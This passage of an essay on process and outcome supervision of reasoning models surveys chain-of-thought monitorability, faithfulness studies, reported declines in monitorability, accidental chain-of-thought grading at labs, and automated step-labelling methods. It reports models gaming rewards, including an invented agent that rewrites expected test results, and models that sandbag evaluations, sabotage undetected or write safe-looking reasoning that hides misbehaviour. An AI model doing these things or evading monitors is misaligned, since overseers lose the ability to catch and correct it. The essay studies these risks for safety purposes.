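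Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, another senior author of the paper, appears to have written a reply disputing this history. The next commenter calls the writer "Rohin", and the reply describes Google DeepMind from the inside. The writer said that many people at OpenAI had explicitly preferred outcome-based training *for safety reasons*, to keep optimisation pressure off the chain of thought. At Google DeepMind, perhaps five to ten people out of thousands had favoured process-based training on safety grounds. The writer would be surprised if the idea had been central to Anthropic's thinking, and concluded that there had never been a line against outcome-based training, except perhaps at Anthropic, which had publicly endorsed process-based training.

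The next commenter also remembered that some safety researchers had tried to hold a firm position, but most had not. These are a few people's recollections, and the numbers are rough. The recollections match the written record on one point: the published endorsements of 2022 and 2023 came from small groups at a few organisations. If the reply is right, OpenAI's 2023 announcement reflected one side of a disagreement within the company, and OpenAI trained o1 according to the other side's view.

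The reply's writer remained "personally keen" on process supervision but saw no reason to object to outcome rewards on short tasks with verifiable answers. The choice between them mattered much more for long tasks with no clear measure of success, where the writer considered it unsettled because reasoning models had existed for only about a year. Ought had wanted process supervision for the same kind of task.

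The first commenter also noted that developers had adopted outcome-based training as soon as it became useful, and expected them to abandon the newer rule against training on the chain of thought about as quickly if breaking it brought a substantial gain. Another participant described how this might happen. A company could find more and more bad thoughts in its models' reasoning, notice that penalising them reduces bad behaviour after release, and come under commercial pressure to penalise them.

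### Whether the reasoning is really free of pressure

Other participants in the forum discussion doubted the premise that training leaves a reasoning model's chain of thought alone. One sceptic pointed out that users can get Gemini to reason in emoji and Claude to reason in Spanish about a question in English, though neither helps the model get the right answer. In one case, a polite request was enough to make Claude reason towards a wrong answer. The sceptic argued that if training had shaped the reasoning only for correctness, a model's habit of pleasing the user should not override that training so easily.

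A defender answered that most reasoning models learn to follow instructions before their reinforcement learning begins. Training on outcomes then moves their reasoning away from ordinary helpfulness, the defender argued, but some of the instruction-following survives. The defender had asked two DeepSeek models to write the word "think" twenty times and do no other reasoning. The ordinary model complied easily, while R1 was likely to go on thinking for more than a minute. This informal test proves little, but it suggests that the two models do different kinds of reasoning.

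In their position paper, Korbak and colleagues concede to sceptics that training the answer to look good can also make the reasoning look good, because the same weights usually produce both. Human raters who see the reasoning may also let it affect their judgement of the answer. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training only on outputs can teach a model to write safe-looking reasoning that conceals bad behaviour. A developer who strictly follows a rule against rewarding reasoning can therefore still put some training pressure on it.

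One of the position paper's authors replied to the sceptic that the argument from necessity mattered more. On this argument, a model doing a hard enough task would still have to write down part of its thinking, even if training had directly rewarded its reasoning for looking harmless. The author would be less optimistic in that case but would still consider monitoring worth studying.

### What training on outcomes does to legibility

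Legibility and faithfulness can move in opposite directions, and outcome and process rewards may affect them differently. After R1's release, a forum commenter argued that outcome rewards favour faithfulness, because the model benefits from using what it has written, but work against legibility, because the model may discover strategies that people don't recognise. On this argument, process rewards work against faithfulness because they favour a certain kind of text whether or not it contributes to the answer. This is a prediction based on incentives, and the available measurements support part of it.

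Outcome rewards do seem to reduce legibility, as R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese suggests. The reward that DeepSeek added to discourage such mixing in R1 is a simple proportion:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

A chain of thought with 900 English words out of 1,000 would earn 0.9 if English were the target.

*DeepSeek-R1* tests this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model's language consistency gradually deteriorated during reinforcement learning. With it, consistency remained stable, math performance was about the same and coding performance was slightly worse. If readable reasoning counts as a safety benefit, the drop in coding performance was a small alignment tax. It is hardly a reason for a developer to give up readable reasoning, but it contrasts with the negative tax that OpenAI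 reported for process supervision in 2023.

The language reward measures only a small part of legibility, because a passage can be entirely in English and still be impossible to follow. This narrowness also limits the danger, because a model that writes "I will edit the tests" in plain English earns full marks, so the reward gives it no reason to hide the plan. Rewarding the form of reasoning may therefore be compatible with monitoring in a way that rewarding its apparent intentions is not.

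*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, a 2024 OpenAI study by Kirchner and colleagues, tested legibility with human readers. It found that training a model only for correct answers to grade-school math problems could make its solutions harder to check. The researchers then trained small verifiers to predict whether a solution was correct, and trained two kinds of prover against them. "Helpful" provers tried to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and "sneaky" provers tried to write wrong solutions that would fool it. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful provers' solutions and worse at judging the sneaky provers' solutions.

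The study supports one part of the case for process supervision, since answer-only training damaged legibility and a reward from a verifier helped restore it. But the verifier scored whole solutions and learned from whether the final answer was right, so the improvement did not require step labels. The sneaky provers also show that legibility can mislead, because the kind of pressure that makes sound arguments easier to check can make false ones more convincing when the goal is to deceive.

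### Measuring faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is harder to measure than legibility because nobody can read the network's computation directly. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with a hint at the answer and, when the hint changed a model's response, checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. The disclosure rate was often below 20%. Outcome-based training at first made the reasoning more faithful, which is consistent with the argument from incentives, but the improvement levelled off well short of full disclosure.

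A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, so this result may be less damaging for monitoring than it looks. Korbak and colleagues object that such tests mostly use simple questions and don't separate what a model tends to write from what it *needs* to write. In a 2025 paper, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied harder tasks and found that models struggle to evade monitors when they need to write out their reasoning. Together, the hint study and this paper suggest that the absence of a bad thought from the reasoning is weak evidence on easy tasks and stronger evidence on hard ones.

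A developer who uses a monitor mainly wants to know how much misbehaviour it catches, even if the reasoning is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, to measure this. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, sorts the evaluations into three types. *Intervention* tests change the task, such as by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can detect the change's influence. *Process* tests check whether a monitor can tell how the model reached its answer. *Outcome-property* tests check whether it can detect a property of the result, such as a reward hack.

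OpenAI later released many of the evaluations, with code for the metric, which it calls g-mean². This is

g-mean² = (share of misbehaviour the monitor flags) × (share of good behaviour it leaves unflagged).

A monitor that flags 80% of the bad cases and does not flag 90% of the good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the bad cases but scores 1 × 0 = 0, because it also flags every good one.

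Guan and colleagues also tracked two of OpenAI's leading models through reinforcement learning and found no material loss of monitorability on average. But on certain tasks that the models could solve with less reasoning, such as science questions with a hint in the prompt, the chain of thought became shorter during training and monitorability fell. This fits the argument from necessity, since the loss occurred on tasks that least required written reasoning.

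It was also reassuring that models seemed bad at shaping their own reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this limitation as good news for oversight. A model that cannot control what it writes while thinking, even when asked to, will probably struggle to keep a plan out of the text.

### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

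That reassurance lasted about six months. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly available model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better able to control its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to Forkast, a trade news site, the controllability score rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the fall in monitorability as "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths.

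When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

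OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The decline in monitorability makes this result harder to interpret, because where flags depend on what the model writes, fewer flags could mean that it misbehaves less or that it discloses less.

OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September to clarify a related limitation. One of the card's measures counts how often the model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it, and the revised card emphasises that this measure detects only reasoning that appears in the chain of thought. The card also warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that this absence should be read alongside the limits of monitoring.

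The cause of the decline is disputed. Astra uses *recurrent depth*, which lets the network repeat part of its internal computation and so do more reasoning between written tokens. Korbak and colleagues had warned in 2025 that such designs were a threat, because a model that can reason at greater length internally needs less written working memory. In the example of 1,000 operations, a network could finish the task without writing down any intermediate results if it ran its 100 layers ten times before writing its first token.

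According to the LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes little or none of the loss of monitorability to recurrent depth, but the post's author has doubts. Whether the cause was this architecture or some other part of training, refraining from process supervision is not enough to keep reasoning monitorable. A rule against rewarding the reasoning may therefore protect less than its supporters hoped.

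### What laboratories do in practice

OpenAI still tries to avoid grading the chain of thought. In September 2026, it called preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program", but said Astra's results also showed the need for ways to audit alignment beyond reading the reasoning. Its policy for reasoning models is that automated graders used in reinforcement learning should not score the chain of thought. A grader is usually a language model that reads a record of what the model being trained did and scores it, so the policy works only if the developer removes the reasoning from that record every time.

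In 2026, OpenAI discovered through a new automated check that it had accidentally let graders read the reasoning during some of the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. The company's analysis found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined the evidence and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

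Anthropic made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the reward had access to about 8% of the chains of thought during Claude Mythos's training, and that the problem also affected Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood worries that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look like an accident, and that later models could inherit the habit if developers use the affected models to start their training. Redwood adds that Anthropic's published case for the models' safety did not rely much on monitorability, so preserving monitorability had not been a top priority.

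These accidents are the closest thing to a test of light process supervision in widely used models. OpenAI's results suggest that a small amount doesn't necessarily cause visible damage. They can't show how much is safe, because nobody designed the exposure as an experiment, and a model that had learned to conceal its intentions might also do well on the tests for concealment.

Other developers have supervised reasoning on purpose. In December 2024, three months after OpenAI had said it could not train policy compliance onto o1's chain of thought, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) described how it had taught its o-series models, including o1, to reason about its safety policies. The company called the method "a combination of process- and outcome-based supervision". It works as follows:

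1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model a prompt together with the relevant safety policy, and the model writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
3. A reward model that knows the policy filters out poor examples.
4. OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model to imitate the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
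5. Reinforcement learning then adds further reward from a reward model with access to the policy.

In OpenAI's example, a user sends a request in a simple letter-substitution code and tells the model to answer without showing the decoded message. The user wants an untraceable way to take payments on a pornography site. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, notes that the user is trying to trick it, and works through the policy on helping people evade the police. It then refuses.

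This method is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the September statement, because OpenAI trained policy compliance onto the chain of thought by having the model imitate reasoning that complies with its policies. The two positions fit together better if the danger lies in rewarding the reasoning. Imitation shows the model what good reasoning looks like, but doesn't reward it for finding new ways to satisfy a judge. OpenAI draws this distinction in the full paper on the method, explaining that it hid the chain of thought from the reward model during reinforcement learning to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning.

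Once a model has learned to recite safety policy, a recital in its chain of thought gives an overseer weaker evidence of what drives its behaviour. But OpenAI reports that o1 became better both at refusing malicious requests and at accepting harmless ones. By OpenAI's measures, then, performance on safety tests did improve, even if the chain of thought became less candid. Those tests are closer to what safety researchers care about than the share of MATH problems solved.

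DeepSeek used both approaches in training R1. After the model had learned to reason, DeepSeek trained it to be helpful and harmless using two reward models. The helpfulness reward scored only the final summary, to minimise interference with the reasoning, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. The safety reward scored the whole response, including the reasoning, to catch harmful content anywhere in it. DeepSeek had trained the safety reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe.

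DeepSeek had a sensible reason to check R1's reasoning, since it publishes the chain of thought and a user could find dangerous instructions there. But a response that considers a harmful plan and then rejects it could score worse than one that never mentions the plan, and this incentive worries Korbak and colleagues. DeepSeek applied the pressure only briefly, using the learned rewards in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage of training because longer use led to reward hacking.

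Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether developers should show the chain of thought to users. Users could report problems that developers had missed, but developers would face legal and reputational pressure to make the reasoning look safe. That pressure would give them a motive for process supervision unrelated to accuracy or alignment.

### Where the two safety views agree and conflict

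Supporters of both views fear that a system rewarded for results will find means nobody wanted. Both views also require people to understand the reasoning, and their supporters distrust any measure that training has optimised too hard. Stuhlmüller and Byun raised this objection to outcome measures in 2022, and supporters of monitoring apply it to reasoning.

Supporters of process supervision and supporters of monitoring disagree about what to do when a model has a bad thought. The first group wants to penalise the thought so that the model learns to think differently. The second wants to leave it where an overseer can see it and block the action that would follow. Penalising the thought is better if it removes the intention behind it, but if it removes only the words, the model remains equally dangerous and becomes harder to catch.

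The two positions also concern different kinds of reasoning. In Ought's example of a literature review, each step produces work that the next step uses. If the system can pass information between steps only through that work, it can't easily write one thing and do another. In a chain of thought, the same network writes the whole text and carries information forward in its activations, so the text can differ from the computation. An objection to rewarding a reasoning model's private notes may therefore be a strong argument against applying a process reward model to those notes without refuting Ought's original proposal.

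The evidence for the legibility claim is mixed. Answer-only training made reasoning harder to read, as supporters of process supervision had predicted, and rewards for consistency or checkability helped. But supporters had also hoped that endorsed reasoning would be informative, and the pressure that makes reasoning look acceptable can make it less informative. Lightman and colleagues' experiment can't resolve this, because they used the reward model to choose among finished solutions, which put no pressure on the generator to hide anything.

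Monitoring has a matching weakness, because it leaves the incentive to cheat in place and depends on catching the cheating. In the invented example, the agent trained only on passing the tests learns to cheat every time. A monitor might stop it, but the agent would still cheat whenever the monitor failed. Some people who favour monitoring still see value in process supervision because it aims to prevent such an agent from developing.

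Korbak and colleagues leave room for such a compromise. They think it possible, "though far from clear", that the right kind of process supervision would make models considerably better aligned. They warn against protecting today's monitorability unconditionally, because a developer might reasonably accept a slightly less monitorable model if process supervision made it much better aligned. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the paper, Korbak said most policies on the subject involve complex trade-offs. He made an exception for measuring monitorability and using the results to decide how to train and release models, which he said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss in their system cards.

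To make that trade, a developer would need to know how much process supervision changed both what a model does when it can gain by cheating and what a monitor can detect in that same model, but final-answer accuracy on MATH doesn't measure either effect.

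## Whether step labels record human judgement or the chance of a right answer

The safety case for process supervision depends on who decides that a step is good. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted people who understood the step to decide, and Lightman and colleagues paid people to do so for PRM800K. Few of the teams that built PRMs afterwards could afford that, and from late 2023 many of them used a program to label steps instead. The usual program has a model finish the solution from that step several times and counts how often the final answer is right, without examining the step itself.

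### Labelling a step by finishing the solution

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, set out a widely copied version of this method. They define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", and measure it as follows:

1. Take a problem with a known answer and a solution that a model has written in steps.
2. Cut the solution off after step t, and have a language model (the "completer") finish it K times.
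3. Compare the K final answers with the known one.
4. Give the step a *soft* label, the share of continuations that were right, or a *hard* label, which is 1 if at least one was right and 0 otherwise.

As a formula,

soft label of step t = (continuations from step t that reach the known answer) / K.

Suppose a problem asks for the price of 12 tickets at $15 each plus a $20 booking fee, and the first step of a solution states that 12 × 15 = 170. The completer finishes the solution eight times. In six continuations it corrects the product to 180 and answers $200. In the other two it keeps 170 and answers $190. The soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1, although the step is false and a PRM800K labeller would have marked it negative. Conversely, a correct step that begins a difficult argument gets a label of 0 if the completer can't finish the argument in eight tries. The label therefore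 depends on the completer's ability as well as on the step.

Hard labels also mark more false steps correct as K grows. If the completer reaches the right answer from a false step one time in ten, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 1 − 0.9ᴷ, which is 34% for four continuations and 57% for eight. The Math-Shepherd team saw signs of this when they labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more continuations, and they suspected false positives. They still trained the PRM on hard labels from eight continuations, partly because hard labels were easier to fit into standard software, and they found little difference in the PRM's performance between hard and soft labels.

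The method worked well enough that others adopted it. The team labelled about 440,000 solutions without paying anyone to read them. To test their PRM, they had a version of LLaMA2-70B write 256 solutions to each of the 500 MATH problems. The PRM picked a correct solution 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. Reinforcement learning with the PRM's step rewards raised the MATH score of the smaller Mistral-7B from 28.6% to 33.0%, while using an ORM raised it to 31.3%. The team's PRM also beat one trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data, and to OpenAI's labellers having read GPT-4's solutions, which look different from LLaMA's.

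### A faster search for the first error

Finishing a solution eight times from every step takes a lot of computation. OmegaPRM, the Google DeepMind method described in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduces it with a binary search. The method takes a solution with a wrong answer and generates continuations from the midpoint. If any of them reaches the right answer, it presumes the first half is sound and searches the second half. If all of them fail, it searches the first half. For a solution cut into 16 pieces, this takes about four rounds of eight continuations, or 32 in total, compared with 128 for checking every piece.

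The search finds the first error only if the error goes uncorrected. In the ticket problem, continuations from a point after the false product would often reach the right answer, so the search would look for the mistake in later steps.

OmegaPRM also stores the continuations in a tree, so that later searches can start from any of them. To decide which failed continuation to examine next, it favours those with a high value of

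0.5^(1 − c) × 0.9^(length / 500),

where c is the share of successful continuations from the same starting point, and length is in tokens. It adds a bonus for starting points it has rarely visited. A failed continuation of 500 tokens scores about 0.76 if c is 0.75, and about 0.54 if c is 0.25. The formula thus picks out failures that the model should have avoided, an idea the team took from OpenAI's search for convincing wrong answers.

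With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels and the exhaustive method produced 200,000. The team trained a PRM on 1.5 million of OmegaPRM's labels. In the headline result, Gemini Pro's success rate on the 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that gain came from sampling 64 solutions and taking a vote, which reached 67.2% without any PRM. Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores added 2.2 points. Using a PRM trained on PRM800K instead added 0.4.

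The method had moved far from its origins by the time OmegaPRM counted any run of consecutive tokens as a step. The team suspected that a PRM doesn't need steps that make sense as units, and they may be right when the goal is to predict success. But Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted each step to be meaningful by itself so that a person could judge it, which isn't possible with half a sentence.

### Rewarding progress towards the answer

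A score of 0.75 depends on the earlier steps as well as the one being scored. The step lowered the chance of success if that chance was already 0.9, but raised it sharply if it was 0.3. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) therefore rewards each step for the change it makes in the chance of success. The paper contrasts this with the "conventional belief", which it attributes to Lightman, Uesato and their colleagues, that process rewards should measure whether steps are correct or relevant. It argues that a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the answer, so correctness may be the wrong thing to reward.

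Progress rewards have a simple mathematical property. Let V₀ be the chance of success given only the problem, and Vₜ the chance after step t. The reward for step t is

rₜ = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁.

After the last step, H, the answer is either right or wrong, so V_H is the outcome itself, 1 or 0. When we add up the rewards, each intermediate chance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H = (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_H − V_{H−1}) = V_H − V₀.

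The step rewards add up to the outcome minus V₀, the starting chance of success, which is the same for every attempt at the problem. If a four-step attempt starts with a 0.40 chance of success and moves to 0.55, 0.25, 0.75 and finally 1, its rewards are +0.15, −0.30, +0.50 and +0.25, which add up to 0.60, or 1 − 0.40. Any failed attempt at the same problem totals −0.40. A solution that contains an absurd step but still reaches the right answer totals 0.60, the same as a flawless one.

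Progress rewards can still be useful because they give the policy feedback on each step, marking, for example, the second as bad and the third as good. Lightman and colleagues claimed this credit assignment as the practical advantage of step labels. But the total reward does not reflect what a person thinks of the steps.

The derivation assumes that the values of V are exact and that training counts early and late rewards equally. With discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, the intermediate terms no longer cancel. Real PRMs don't supply exact values. Cinquin and Pleiss (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested a Qwen model and its PRM on 23 problems and found that the scores approximated the chance of success poorly and became less reliable as the reasoning got longer. Such errors can make the total reward differ from the outcome,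 but they don't bring it closer to human preferences, because they are only mistakes about how likely the answer is to be right.

Setlur and colleagues point out that if progress is measured by the training policy's own chance of reaching a right answer, adding progress rewards produces the same updates as outcome rewards alone. They therefore measure progress with a second model, the "prover", which tries to finish the solution from each point. The progress rewards for a whole solution still add up to the outcome minus a constant, because whether the final answer is right doesn't depend on the prover. But their training method credits each step only with its own progress, and not with what later steps gain or lose, so the choice of prover affects which steps the policy learns to try. Nearly every step earns close to zero if the prover is so strong that it succeeds from almost any point,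 or so weak that it almost always fails. Provers of middling ability gave the best results.

In experiments with Google's Gemma models on MATH, beam search guided by progress rewards was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an ORM. Beam search keeps the most promising partial solutions at each step and extends them. In reinforcement learning, combining progress rewards with outcome rewards gave over 6% higher accuracy than using an ORM and needed about a fifth or a sixth as many samples. Earlier automatic PRMs had gained only 1% to 2%. Step rewards may therefore still improve performance when used in training, even though DeepSeek gave up on PRMs, but this evidence is for step rewards that measure progress towards the answer.

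### Step rewards from outcome labels alone

Implicit PRMs dispense with step labels altogether. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), a model learns to predict whether complete solutions are right, with its score for a solution y to a problem x written as

score(y) = β × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a reference model and β is a scaling constant. Training raises the score of right solutions and lowers that of wrong ones. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so taking the logarithm splits the score into a sum with one part per token. Adding up the parts for the tokens in a step gives the reward for that step. A step that is twice as likely under π as under π_ref gets a reward of β log 2, or about 0.69β.

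Implicit process rewards also add up to a judgement of the outcome, by construction. *MT-RewardTree* (2025), which applies the idea to machine translation, describes the implicit process reward as an exact expectation of the outcome reward. The implicit PRM in the 2024 study gained nothing from further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels, which would make sense if those labels mostly summarised the same outcomes.

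PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) uses this approach during reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it derives step rewards from outcome labels alone during training and combines them with the ordinary outcome reward. A developer with an answer key can run it even if no human or machine has judged any of the steps.

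### Whether these models notice wrong steps

A PRM trained on outcomes might still learn to recognise bad reasoning, as the ORM trained by Uesato and colleagues seemed to. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, can test this. It collects 3,400 solutions by 12 language models to problems ranging from GSM8K to olympiad level. People with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution, or recorded that there was none. Three of them had to agree, with up to five consulted, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement. Because the annotators struggled with the harder problems, the team gave them reference solutions, so here too people judged steps knowing the outcome.

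A PRM has to find the same first error. Its result is an F1 score, which combines its accuracy a on flawed solutions with its accuracy b on sound ones:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A PRM that accepts everything has a = 0 and scores 0, as does one that finds fault with everything.

The annotations also show that, among solutions with right answers, the share containing an error rose steeply with difficulty, from 3.5% for GSM8K and 18.8% for MATH to 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the two hardest sets. These aren't natural frequencies for any one model, since the team balanced the sample across models of different strengths. On hard problems, where labels based on continuations would be most valuable, the trend undermines them, because many of the "successful" continuations are probably unsound themselves.

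In a second study, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the Qwen team compared three kinds of label by training PRMs on each from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They measured how often each PRM picked a right answer from eight solutions, averaged over seven sets of problems, and how well it found errors in ProcessBench.

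| What the step label records | Training samples | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether continuations reach the answer | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgement of the step | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| A person's judgement of the step (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two measures rank the PRMs in opposite orders. The differences in picking right answers are small, and all three PRMs did slightly worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%. The differences in finding errors are large, and the PRM trained on human labels did best, with less than a third as much training data. PRM800K contains different solutions from the other two sets, but the first two rows use the same solutions with different labels, so the labels must account for the gap between those rows. Labels from continuations did best on GSM8K, with an F1 of 74.0 against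 68.2 for human labels. On Omni-MATH, their F1 fell to 19.8, against 44.3 for human labels.

The ProcessBench cases most relevant to safety are the 521 solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, because checking the final answer doesn't reveal the error. A PRM that the Qwen team trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in 3.8% of them, averaged across the four sets of problems. Two implicit PRMs located it in 23.5% and 27.4%, and the PRM trained on human labels in 38.2%. These averages give a lot of weight to GSM8K, which supplies only seven of the cases, but the gap between Math-Shepherd's labels and human ones is also large on MATH alone, at 9.6% against 50.0%.

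Zhang and colleagues also looked at which step PRMs score lowest. Several publicly released PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's and the two implicit ones, scored the final step lowest in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs were largely scoring the answer. The team calls this a shift from process to outcome and attributes it to developers tuning PRMs to do well at best-of-N selection.

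The right way to combine step scores also changes. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which makes sense if each is the probability that one step is correct. But a PRM trained on continuations predicts, at every step, the chance that the final answer will be right. If it gives 0.75 after each of four steps, the predicted chance of a right answer is 0.75, and multiplying the scores would wrongly give 0.32. In the Qwen team's tests, such PRMs chose answers best when the team used only the last score, which effectively makes them ORMs.

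### Judges that write out their reasons

The best results on ProcessBench came from models that explain their verdicts. Zheng and colleagues prompted general language models to check a solution paragraph by paragraph and identify the first one with an error. Among the models of late 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and OpenAI's o1-mini 87.9. The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 56.5, and the Math-Shepherd PRM scored 31.5. In the paper's example, QwQ checks the claim that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ). It substitutes 30° for θ, finds that the two sides have opposite signs, and correctly identifies the paragraph containing the claim.

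Later work has tried to build this ability into PRMs. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) presents ThinkPRM, which writes a chain of thought to verify every step of a solution. Without further training, large reasoning models used as judges tended to repeat themselves or loop without reaching a verdict. A small amount of training on synthetic critiques substantially reduced the problem. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains judges without ground-truth answers in three formats: one gives only a verdict on the answer, another adds a verdict on each step, and the last writes a rationale before each verdict. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise transfers a language model's ability to find the first error to a dedicated PRM.

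Judgements of individual steps still appear to matter in recent comparisons. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a new training method that beats an ordinary supervised PRM on ProcessBench by 9.2%. But the Qwen team's PRM, which was trained with far more process supervision, was the strongest overall, and a PRM trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1.

### What this does to the claim of vindication

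A "process" reward can be outcome supervision spread over the steps. Progress rewards and implicit PRMs are the clearest examples, and labels based on continuations come close. Results from these methods may support the performance claim in the sense that scoring steps helps, but not in the sense that mattered for safety, which is that rewarding reasoning *people endorse* does not reduce performance. The adoption claim is also weaker, because developers who adopted PRMs for their performance often adopted a version that no longer used human judgement.

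When the invented agent that can edit its file of expected test results writes "I will replace the expected results with my program's output", all eight continuations pass, so the step gets the highest possible label. If the agent would otherwise have worked honestly and passed 30% of the time, the step's progress reward is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A person reading the step could have refused to endorse it, but the automatic label measures only whether the tests will pass.

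Automatic labelling also gives up the other benefit that Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped for, supervision of tasks whose outcomes nobody can observe in time. OmegaPRM needs a known answer for every problem, which its developers list as a limitation. Labelling advice on a 20-year policy by finishing the plan and checking the result would take 20 years.

A defender of process supervision can reply that the term has never referred only to labelling steps by the chance of a right answer. People and language models can also judge the steps, and the Qwen team found that PRMs trained on these judgements were better at detecting bad steps. These labels depend on the step itself, so a judge can reject 12 × 15 = 170 without considering whether a later step corrects it. A PRM trained on such judgements can therefore penalise a bad route to a right answer, which supports the soundness half of the legibility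 claim.

Having judges label the steps preserves less of the incentive claim. The judges are asked only whether a step is correct, so they would pass a correct step towards cheating. A language model judge also replaces the person whose understanding was supposed to make the system safe. Anthropic allowed for "humans or their proxies", but a proxy helps only as far as its judgement is good. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, warns that step labels from language models can be inaccurate and systematically biased. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that using the same family of judges for both the reward and the evaluation makes the test circular.

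Combining the two kinds of label can make supervision depend on the outcome again in a way that's easy to miss. The Qwen team trained its best PRMs only on solutions where a language model's judgement and the continuations agreed about where the error was, about 40% of the data. This removed a lot of noise, but it would also tend to remove solutions with a wrong step that doesn't affect the answer, since the language model marks the step as wrong while the continuations still reach the right answer. The resulting PRMs still found more than half of such errors in ProcessBench, so the filter can't have done much damage there.

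Their largest PRM and an ORM of the same size were almost equally accurate when choosing the best of eight solutions, at 69.3% and 68.9%. But on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, the PRM scored 78.3 and the ORM 38.9. Comparing only the final answers they chose, as OpenAI did with its reward models in 2023, would have missed this difference.

### What PRM researchers say they are trying to do

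Most of this research isn't presented as safety work. Wang and colleagues and the OmegaPRM team both aimed to raise accuracy without the cost of human annotation. Setlur and colleagues treated process rewards as a means of finding correct final answers as efficiently as possible. None of them set out to encode human preferences about reasoning, so it would be unfair to fault them for not doing so.

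The teams that test for wrong steps come closer to the older motives. Zhang and colleagues worry that plausible but flawed steps undermine trust in a model's reasoning even when its answers are right. *Process Reward Models That Think* lists interpretability among the advantages of written critiques, though these make the judge's decision easier to interpret, not the reasoning of the policy it judges. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes another benchmark, PRMBench, which sorts errors under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. *GPRM* (2026) extends the testing to agents, using a benchmark for finding the earliest critical error in tasks such as online shopping.

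ProcessBench has the most explicit safety aim. Zheng and colleagues present it as a step towards *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI systems that match or exceed human ability. They argue that the errors they found in solutions with right answers show a limitation of rewarding only final answers. The errors they list for their annotators are mathematical, logical and conceptual mistakes and missing justifications, and the list does not include attempts to deceive.

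## Whether rewarding steps prevents gaming of the reward

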